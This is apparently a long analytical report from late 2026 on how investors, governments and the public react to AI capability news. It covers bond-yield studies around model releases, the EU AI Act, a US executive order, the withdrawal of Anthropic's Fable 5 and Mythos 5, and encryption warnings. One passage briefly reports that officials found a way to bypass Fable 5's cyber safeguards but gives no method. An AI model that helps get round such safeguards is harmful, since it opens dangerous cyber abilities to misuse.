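In September 2026 several AI leaders argued for slower progress, apparently against their own commercial interests. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, quickly agreed, according to the Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety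 researcher at Anthropic, responded that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on CNBC.

These statements would be stronger evidence of alarm if the companies had given up more by making them. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, who pointed out that no company had announced a halt to training and that until they did, "they're not actually slowing down". A joint slowdown would also hurt each company less than slowing down alone, because none would fall behind the others and all could spend less on the race. Leaders could therefore support a joint slowdown out of fear, self-interest or both.

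Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they allege that the leaders' public agreement broke antitrust law and that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They say the coordination began in July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself and that all of them may ask for regulation or an exemption, but they object to an agreement among competitors.

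Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Whatever the court decides, the suit makes leaders' statements harder to interpret. A chief executive who publicly agrees with a rival that models are improving too fast may give the plaintiffs evidence. If he is silent after the next strong model, the reason could as easily be legal advice as a lack of concern.

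### Why AI should affect interest rates

Investors reveal something about their expectations when they trade, even if they never state a forecast. To infer those expectations, economists often start with government bonds, because they have no direct connection to AI. If bond prices change after a new model comes out, investors have probably changed their expectations for the whole economy, not just for one company.

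Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a paper first posted in January 2023. People who expect to be much richer in 2040, or who doubt they will be alive then, have less reason to save today. When people save less, borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation) to attract money. But people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or unemployed may save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate.

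A standard textbook model combines these effects in one formula:

r ≈ ρ + p + γg − ½γ²σ²

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer spending now to spending later, and p is the annual probability of an event after which money no longer matters, such as extinction or abundance so great that nobody needs savings. Expected annual growth in consumption is g, and the standard deviation of that growth, σ, measures how uncertain it is. Finally, γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they become richer.

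If γ is 2, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real interest rate by two points. Economists in the Chicago Fed survey raised their growth forecast for the late 2040s by one point when they assumed rapid AI progress. An annual extinction risk of 1% would add one point to the rate. If the standard deviation of growth rose from 2% to 5%, the rate would fall by about 0.4 points. So investors who expected AI to bring either explosive growth or catastrophe should push long-term rates up noticeably, unless they also became very uncertain about growth.

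### Bond yields around 30 model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) found that long-term rates fell instead. The paper examined US Treasury bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until it pays out. On average, yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around a release and stayed lower for about six weeks.

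A bond's payments are fixed, so its yield falls when its price rises. For a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the yield raises the price by about 2%. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, an article on an earlier version of the study that covered 15 releases, mistakenly reports that bond prices fell. Andrews told MIT Sloan that he found the direction of the change "very, very surprising".

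Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Some news probably leaks, since companies often give outsiders early access. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Andrews and Farboodi used the Metaculus question on general AI to separate releases that impressed forecasters from those that disappointed them. They classed a release as news of faster progress if the median forecast moved earlier between 15 trading days before it and 15 days after it, and as news of slower progress if the median moved later. Seventeen releases counted as news of faster progress and 13 as news of slower progress. Most of the fall in yields came around the releases classed as faster progress, and yields did not clearly move in either direction around the others.

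### Ruling out chance

Wars, elections and central bank meetings also move bond yields, and 30 dates is a small sample. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated the whole calculation for 5,000 placebo sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates in each year as the real releases. If yields fell further around the real releases than around the dates in nearly all the placebo sets, chance was an unlikely explanation.

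Random dates may not resemble real release dates, because companies react to each other and sometimes release models close together. In a second test, the researchers preserved these clusters by keeping the actual release dates and shifting the history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test needs many months of data after each release, so it could include only 22 of the 30 dates.

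Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect on yields. Researchers commonly treat a value below 0.05 as significant. But Andrews and Farboodi looked at 12 series of yields, for ordinary Treasury bonds and inflation-protected ones (known as TIPS) of various maturities, and anyone who runs 12 tests has a good chance of finding something by luck. To correct for this, they compared the most extreme change among all 12 series with the most extreme change in each placebo. The table gives the corrected p-values:

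| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Faster progress | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Faster progress | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Slower progress | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Slower progress | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only one of the four results for all releases together is significant at the usual level, compared with three of the four for the fall around faster releases. A stricter test would also correct for the choice between two window lengths by doubling the smaller p-value in each row. With random dates, the corrected p-value is 0.014 for faster releases, which is still significant, and 0.078 for all releases, which is not.

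A significant result in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. Andrews and Farboodi tested this more directly by ranking the releases by how far the Metaculus median moved and by how far yields moved, then comparing the two rankings. The rankings matched well over the shorter window (corrected p-value of 0.003) but had no reliable relationship over the longer one (0.441).

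The pattern doesn't depend on a few unusual events. Yields still fell around faster releases when the researchers left out any one, two or three dates, although the fall was no longer statistically significant when they left out certain combinations. One unusual date was in March 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 1 both came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and a bank failure can easily move bond yields. For longer-dated bonds, the fall also remained significant after the researchers allowed for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

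The studies can't rule out that something else moved both bond yields and the Metaculus forecast during the same weeks. This is easiest to imagine in 2025, when many windows overlap because 16 of the 30 dates fall in that year.

### What falling yields might mean

If the textbook model is right, falling yields mean that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, a smaller chance of extinction or abundance, or more uncertainty. Andrews and Farboodi found that uncertainty explained very little. With γ equal to 2, the average release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual chance of extinction or abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to a fall of about 1.5 points in expected growth or 2.9 points in the chance of extinction or abundance.

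These totals are hard to believe. Before ChatGPT, few people thought the world had a 2.9% chance every year of ending or entering an age of plenty. The multiplication is also valid only if investors' expectations didn't change between releases. Investors who expect a strong model about once a month, and buy bonds after each one, should sell some when a month passes without one. Those sales would push yields back up, so yields could fall around every release and still end up where they began.

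A change in the chance of an extreme event can't fully explain the movement in bond prices. Ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds would both be worthless after extinction and pointless in a world of abundance, so a change in the probability of either event should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. But ordinary long-term bonds became more expensive relative to protected ones, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower long-run inflation, although this shift was only marginally significant.

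Three other explanations allow AI to raise growth while yields fall:

- Caleb Maresca's model separates the people who own shares from the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds. Good news about AI makes shareholders richer, but if the others expect lower wages, they want to save more, and yields fall even though the economy as a whole grows faster.
- Ricardo Caballero's explanation depends on how the rich use their money. If most of the gains from AI go to wealthy households, which save a larger share of what they have, some of those savings go into safe bonds.
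- Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should have changed around releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in it.

Yields fell in the data, although AI could also be expected to raise them. If AI makes investment more profitable, firms will want to borrow more, which should push interest rates up. Either this effect was small or something outweighed it.

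None of this explains why yields fell after good news about AI but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not very bad. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases and still rose by 0.5 points around the slower ones. Most of those changes came in 2022 and 2023, because by late 2023 the forecast was already above 95% and had little room to rise.

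Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take seriously the possibility of transformative AI, which they define as AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that AI releases change what investors will pay for bonds unrelated to AI. The size of the implied effect on living standards depends on which explanation for these price changes is correct.

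### Open and closed models

The companies in that study kept their flagship models closed, so customers could use them but not download them. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others released open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) repeated the analysis with 47 models from late 2022 to August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open.

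He found that in the 15 trading days after a closed release, the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds was 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower than before the event window began, while after an open release it was 0.11 to 0.15 points higher. Yields on inflation-protected bonds moved in the same directions, but by less. When he combined all 47 releases, the two movements cancelled out, and he could not distinguish the average effect from zero.

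If the net effect is near zero, the large cumulative changes in beliefs that the closed releases implied may never have happened. The result also makes it harder to attribute the falls in bond yields to AI capabilities themselves, because open and closed models use similar technology. Open models were usually further behind the best available model, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields when he divided the releases by performance or by distance from the leading model.

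Changes in yields also did not clearly differ depending on whether the Metaculus forecast moved earlier or later. This may not contradict Andrews and Farboodi, though it appears to. Metaculus forecasts shifted by similar amounts around open and closed releases, so a group containing both would combine falls in yields with rises. When Björkegren divided the releases by both model type and the direction of the forecast change, yields seemed to fall most around closed models that moved the forecast earlier, as Andrews and Farboodi would expect, but he calls these estimates extremely imprecise.

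Björkegren's evidence that yields rise around open releases is weaker than his evidence that they fall around closed releases or that the two groups differ. In some tests, he could not reliably distinguish the rise from the general trend in yields. The results may also depend on which open models are included. Andrews and Farboodi report results similar to their main ones after adding Meta and DeepSeek to their list, while Björkegren also counts models from Alibaba and Mistral, and smaller open models from Google and OpenAI.

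If the difference is real, one plausible reason is that open and closed models benefit different groups. Björkegren suggests that open models let many more firms build their own systems, and that these firms may have to borrow to do so, which would push yields up. Closed models may direct more of the profit to a few large companies and their shareholders, which in Caballero's explanation would increase saving and push yields down. Investors could then be reacting mainly to who will profit from a release, without a strong view on whether AI will transform the economy.

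### Share prices and the DeepSeek shock

Share prices show more clearly who investors expect to win. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimated how closely each US company's share price followed the growth of AI use. They measured AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models. They then compared the fifth of companies whose shares followed AI use most closely with the fifth that followed it least.

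The most exposed group of stocks gained 1.7% more than the least exposed group over the five trading days around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices, such as company size and recent performance, reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. The response to 36 releases by other companies was smaller. As in the bond market, some of the movement came before the release.

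Some companies' exposure was surprising. AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, had the highest exposure in the S&P 500 index of large US companies, while the chipmaker AMD's was among the most negative. Even outside the weeks of major releases, the more exposed group gained about 0.34% more per week. Borri and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the advantage doesn't come from surprises on release day. Their data cover only January 2024 to April 2026, a period of very rapid growth in AI use, so the pattern may not last.

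Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the S&P 500 or in the shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, around either faster or slower releases. The two studies are compatible because a new model can make investors move money between companies without changing the market's total value.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined share prices around an event on 24 February 2026 that investors took as confirmation of what AI agents could do. Prices fell most among service companies that would lose revenue if AI sped up the modernisation of their clients' systems. Trading in those companies roughly doubled, but it also doubled in a comparison group whose prices held up better, so heavy trading alone was a poor sign of which firms investors thought AI would hurt. The paper presents the result as exploratory.

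The best-known shock followed the release of R1, an open-weight model that pleased many AI users. The Chinese company DeepSeek published it on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers used, lost $589 billion in market value, a record. Björkegren cites a news report that attributes the fall to doubts about AI spending. Investors feared that if a company could build such a strong model cheaply, AI developers might not need to buy so many of Nvidia's chips. On the day investors sold Nvidia shares, a forecaster could reasonably have concluded from R1 that advanced AI would arrive sooner than she had expected.

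The delay also shows how much a study's window matters. A comparison of prices one day before and one day after R1's release would have missed the fall. The fall also came three trading days before Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it is inside the window that Andrews and Farboodi used for Google's model.

Investors also responded when the leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026. On the next trading day, Nvidia closed down 3.3% and AMD 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). In Japan, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10%. But Roytburg reported that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had risen 1.4% to 2% that morning. Luria said they rose because, if progress slows, they can stop building data centres and collect the profits from the ones they have.

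Nvidia's shares fell after a cheap and capable model came out and again after a call for slower progress, because both events suggested that customers might buy fewer chips. Other news also affected the September figures. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, and investors expected the US central bank to raise interest rates that week.

### What prices can't show about beliefs

Very different beliefs about growth can lead to the same interest rate. In the formula above, with γ equal to 2, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the rate by two points. If the standard deviation of growth also rises from 2% to about 10%, the rate falls by two points, which cancels the increase. Somebody watching only the bond market would see no change, even though investors' beliefs about the future would have shifted more than those of almost any forecaster in the surveys.

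Fear of extinction is especially hard to detect in interest rates. An investor who expects a recession can profit by betting on one, but nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will end. An investor who fears extinction can only save less and spend more, and this changes interest rates only if people with a great deal of money do the same. Many of the largest holders of Treasury bonds, such as central banks and insurers, buy them for reasons mostly unrelated to long-run growth or survival.

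Prices also give more weight to people with more money, and they react only to surprises. The release of a strong model should not move prices if investors already expected it or if they think AI doesn't matter. A price chart can't distinguish these two cases, but LEAP can because its participants report what they expected beforehand.

Asset prices also don't show when investors expect a particular AI milestone. Suppose one investor accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 but thinks its economic effects will take 30 years to appear, while another expects no such AI before 2050. They might pay the same price for a 20-year bond, even though they expect the milestone more than two decades apart.

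## How governments and legislators respond to capability news

A parliament may need years to change a law, whereas investors can trade within minutes of a model's release. Governments that act quickly on capability news usually rely on powers they already have. Officials may have planned an action before the release it followed, so timing alone doesn't show that the news caused the action. Drafts that changed after the news, and statements by officials that they acted because of it, are better evidence.

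### ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, based an AI system's obligations on its intended use. Systems used in hiring or in deciding welfare benefits would have to meet strict requirements, while chatbots would face only light transparency rules. This approach works badly when one customer uses a model to write poems and another uses the same model to sort job applications.

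OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament was still working on its version of the AI Act. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2023), it then became clear that the Commission's draft had a significant hole, because it did not address the general-purpose models behind such chatbots. In March 2023 two members of the Parliament, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, presented colleagues with a plan for more obligations on general-purpose AI. Negotiators met on 19 April to confirm a political agreement, but spent the meeting on a technical discussion of general-purpose AI and postponed the deal. Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) attributed the delays to ChatGPT's rise. The Parliament adopted its text by a large majority on 14 June (Sidley, *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI*, 2023). The text distinguished "foundation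 models" from the generative applications, such as ChatGPT, that companies build on them.

ChatGPT changed both the timetable and the Parliament's text, but the idea of regulating general-purpose AI was older. In Firstpost's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence*, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties recalled that experts had recommended it when work on the Act began. Stibbe's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Generative AI* (2023) describes an earlier version of the law that already treated general-purpose AI separately, exempting it from most of the rules and leaving the Commission to decide later which systems should face more. ChatGPT therefore seems to have led legislators to act on advice they had already heard.

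The timing of ChatGPT's release also mattered, because legislators would have had to reopen the law if the EU had already passed it. Even though the law was still pending, the Commission's powers to restrict general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026, three years and eight months after the release.

### Mythos and the June executive order

The US government moved faster in 2026. In the spring, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and said it was too dangerous to release broadly. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gathered the heads of major banks to warn them about it. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, but White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting in a television interview,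 according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Many of the bankers were already in Washington, so the summons was a little less dramatic than the Bloomberg headline suggested.

Mythos was the documented reason for that meeting, but only part of the reason for Bessent's interest in AI. Banks had warned that advanced models could threaten critical infrastructure such as Fedwire, the Federal Reserve system that carried more than $283 trillion in payments in the first quarter of 2026. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reports that banks, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had spent years developing other ways to move money during an outage.

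By May the White House had drafted an executive order under which AI companies could choose to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traces the plan to concern about models such as Mythos. The plan also built on agreements the Commerce Department had signed with leading AI companies earlier in the year to test models before release.

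President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and help China catch up. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

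Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of access to a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The change looks like the result of bargaining rather than new evidence about AI. The concession was substantial, because if the length of the longest task a model can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 77% in 90 days but only 21% in 30.

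*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a process in which evidence of a model's capabilities can lead to government action without a forecast of when AI will reach any milestone. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it and work with officials to choose which trusted partners receive it early.

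The order also states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. This gave companies limited reassurance, because another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block its most dangerous cyber abilities. On 12 June the company received a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company said it therefore had to disable both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict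 access to the most advanced models (*Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked the model's cyber abilities in only one instance and would probably also work on other public models, including GPT-5.5.

The law behind the ban shaped its form more than the risk did. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and officials had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. Because it is an export law, it covers access by foreigners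 but not by Americans, although an American could have used the same technique. The government effectively recalled both models from the market using a power that Congress had designed for a different purpose.

The cause of the action is disputed because the administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to limit their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the model hadn't seriously frightened officials and that the administration was using the law to hurt an opponent. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's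 own publicity, writing that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a munition.

Later events fit the security explanation somewhat better than the feud alone. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that it did so under pressure from the administration, which had no comparable dispute with OpenAI. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. But OpenAI could negotiate before its release, while Anthropic had to withdraw products people were already using, so the dispute may have influenced how harshly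 officials acted even if the security concern was real.

Outsiders can't settle the question because the government published neither the letter nor its reasons. In August it reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Two months later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, still could not establish which models the framework covered. This secrecy limits what forecasters can learn from official alarm. If officials would probably have acted against Anthropic anyway, the ban is weak evidence of how dangerous its models were, and a published test result would be much better evidence.

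### What LEAP's panel had forecast

LEAP's panel forecast this kind of intervention in its ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, ending two days before the US government sent its letter to Anthropic. Participants estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

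The letter didn't meet the criteria because it restricted models that were already public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) adds that researchers would watch whether the government's actions on GPT-5.6 did. Those actions came before the model's full release, but OpenAI limited access at the government's request, so whether they qualify may depend on how much pressure counts as a restriction.

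A qualifying case in June would have surprised the panel. If the median expert's 25% covers the period up to the end of 2028 and is spread evenly over it, each month gets less than one percentage point. The June ban did not quite qualify, but it should still have raised the forecast, because a government that forces a company to withdraw a model about three days after release is probably more willing than most experts thought to block the next one before release.

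Panellists had disagreed about what would prompt a government to act. Those who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos showed that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and pointed to the EU's new powers in August. Those who expected a later one argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes state action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it. Events in June partly supported both sides, since the government acted quickly but on a model already in use.

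The panel's other answers suggest that it didn't expect governments to wait for a disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it occurred, would happen by 2035. Together these answers imply about a 31% chance of such an event by 2035. Someone who held all the median views would think a restricted release by 2034 more than twice as likely as that. In many of the cases where a release was restricted, governments would therefore have to be responding to tests, warnings and other capability news.

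### Restrict, stay ahead of China or wait

Politicians who accept that AI is improving quickly can still draw opposite conclusions. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would prohibit superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its supporters see any of these traits in a model as a reason to stop developing it, regardless of when superintelligence is expected. Reason magazine objected, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), that the definition would cover systems already in use. The bill has not become law. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which concerns the kind of progress METR had measured at Anthropic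 that month.

Trump gave the competing argument when he called off the May ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026), and he did not want to endanger that lead. People who hold this view see little reason to slow down after any capability news, because a strong Chinese model makes the race look closer and a strong American one makes the lead look more valuable. But concern about China doesn't always lead to fewer restrictions. Bessent, who helped shape the June order, also said he aimed to keep the lead over China while balancing innovation and safety. The AI critic Gary Marcus argued that the June ban would weaken the American lead, because Chinese-born researchers at US companies might go home.

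Others prefer to wait for firmer evidence. Bengio and colleagues, who don't recommend a policy, call the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting is harder to justify when models improve faster than researchers can study them, since a finding about one generation may not apply to the next. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the voluntary review, add that governments without a settled process will probably write worse rules in a panic after an attack.

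The administration later tried to combine rapid development with promises of caution. On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord may have been a response to Amodei, but the dates don't prove it.

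### The November midterms

Elections and congressional terms follow a fixed schedule, whatever AI companies announce. Congress drops unfinished bills at the end of each two-year term, so a bill introduced in September 2026 had little time to pass. Its sponsors could still use it to show voters where they stood and to prepare for the new Congress in January 2027.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November 2026. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates from both parties talked about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. This suggests that AI had become important enough for politicians to compete over. WilmerHale expects AI to lead the new Congress's agenda and committees to hold hearings and issue subpoenas.

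In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the AI policy publication Transformer doubts that AI as an issue changed many votes, and finds little sign that it was decisive outside some local races and ballot measures. But groups funded by the AI industry did badly and groups that favour stricter safety rules did well, so politicians may now think it safer to support regulation. Transformer considers strong legislation much more likely now, though Trump would still have to sign it.

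These accounts agree about the agenda, but the effect on votes remains uncertain. A group that backs candidates who were going to win anyway can have a good election without changing the result. The main campaign issues also came from AI's effects on ordinary life and had little to do with new model releases or test scores. Voters angry about their electricity bills may not know or care what METR measured. METR's study of Anthropic could not have changed any votes, because it came out two days after the election. Its main political effect, if any, will be on the legislators who take office in January.

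### The December warnings about encryption

A month after the election, capability news brought one of the fastest official responses so far. Rumours had been spreading that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a famous mathematical problem with implications for encryption. The announcements that followed were easy to confuse because they concerned different kinds of encryption. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reconstruct most of the sequence:

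| Date | Announcement |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that unreleased models found a theoretical attack on "post-quantum" encryption, the newer kind designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers call it impractical. |
| 2 December | The NSA calls for an immediate acceleration of the move to post-quantum encryption, because AI companies have disclosed weaknesses in some encryption now in use. |
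| 2 December | The NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office state jointly that there is no "immediate and widespread threat". |
| 2 December | Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, support the call to upgrade. |
| 3 December | News reports quote British officials, who confirm an undisclosed discovery but see "no immediate threat". |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI state that the discoveries are theirs. |

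In the joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and then consulted closely with officials about what to make public and when. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, but said the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's earlier work on post-quantum encryption and did not affect the new US standards.

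The NSA's own notice described a "significant threat", while its joint notice with the other agencies played down the danger. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, but they can both be right. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the NSA's warning that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Suppose an agency needs two years to replace its encryption and must keep its files secret for another ten. It has a problem today if anyone will be able to break the old encryption within 12 years, even if nobody can do so now. News that brings an attack forward from 20 years away to ten therefore changes what the agency should do immediately.

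In this case officials named the AI discoveries as a reason for acting, so the causal link is well documented. But *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that they had been preparing the move for years because of quantum computers, and that one NSA deadline for the most sensitive government systems was already set for 1 January 2027. AI made an existing plan more urgent. The clearest evidence is that Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish upgrading their systems several years from now and moved the date to the first half of 2027.

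Secrecy was easier to justify here than in June, because naming an algorithm would tell attackers where to look, but it also left the public to guess. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve encryption, two of the most common kinds. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and its price fell sharply that week while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. The joint statement calmed investors only briefly. On 5 December Bitcoin rose about 3%, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

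In their statement, the companies did not say whether Bitcoin's mathematics was affected. If they had decided not to name any algorithms, safe or unsafe, this omission should not have changed anyone's estimate, because they would have left Bitcoin out either way. Investors might still take it as a bad sign, reasoning that the companies would have reassured them if they could.

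## How the general public responds to AI progress

LEAP's public participants hardly changed their forecast of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026, although experts and superforecasters raised theirs. But many Americans have started using AI since 2021, and many more have begun to worry about it, so the steady forecasts may not mean that most people ignore capability news.

Polls about AI give such different impressions because they measure four separate things: whether people have heard of the latest AI models, how soon they expect powerful AI, whether they expect it to do good or harm, and whether they want the government to act. These can vary independently, so somebody who has never heard of METR may want strict safety rules, and somebody who expects superintelligence by 2030 may look forward to it.

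The most common headline of 2026 is that most Americans think AI is developing too fast. This is a judgement about what pace is desirable, though it is easy to misread as a forecast of rapid progress. Someone who thinks AI is improving slowly may still want it to improve more slowly.

### The American surveys of autumn 2026

Several organisations surveyed Americans in September and October 2026, when AI company leaders were calling for a slowdown. The Economist and the polling company YouGov ran their survey from 18 to 21 September. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

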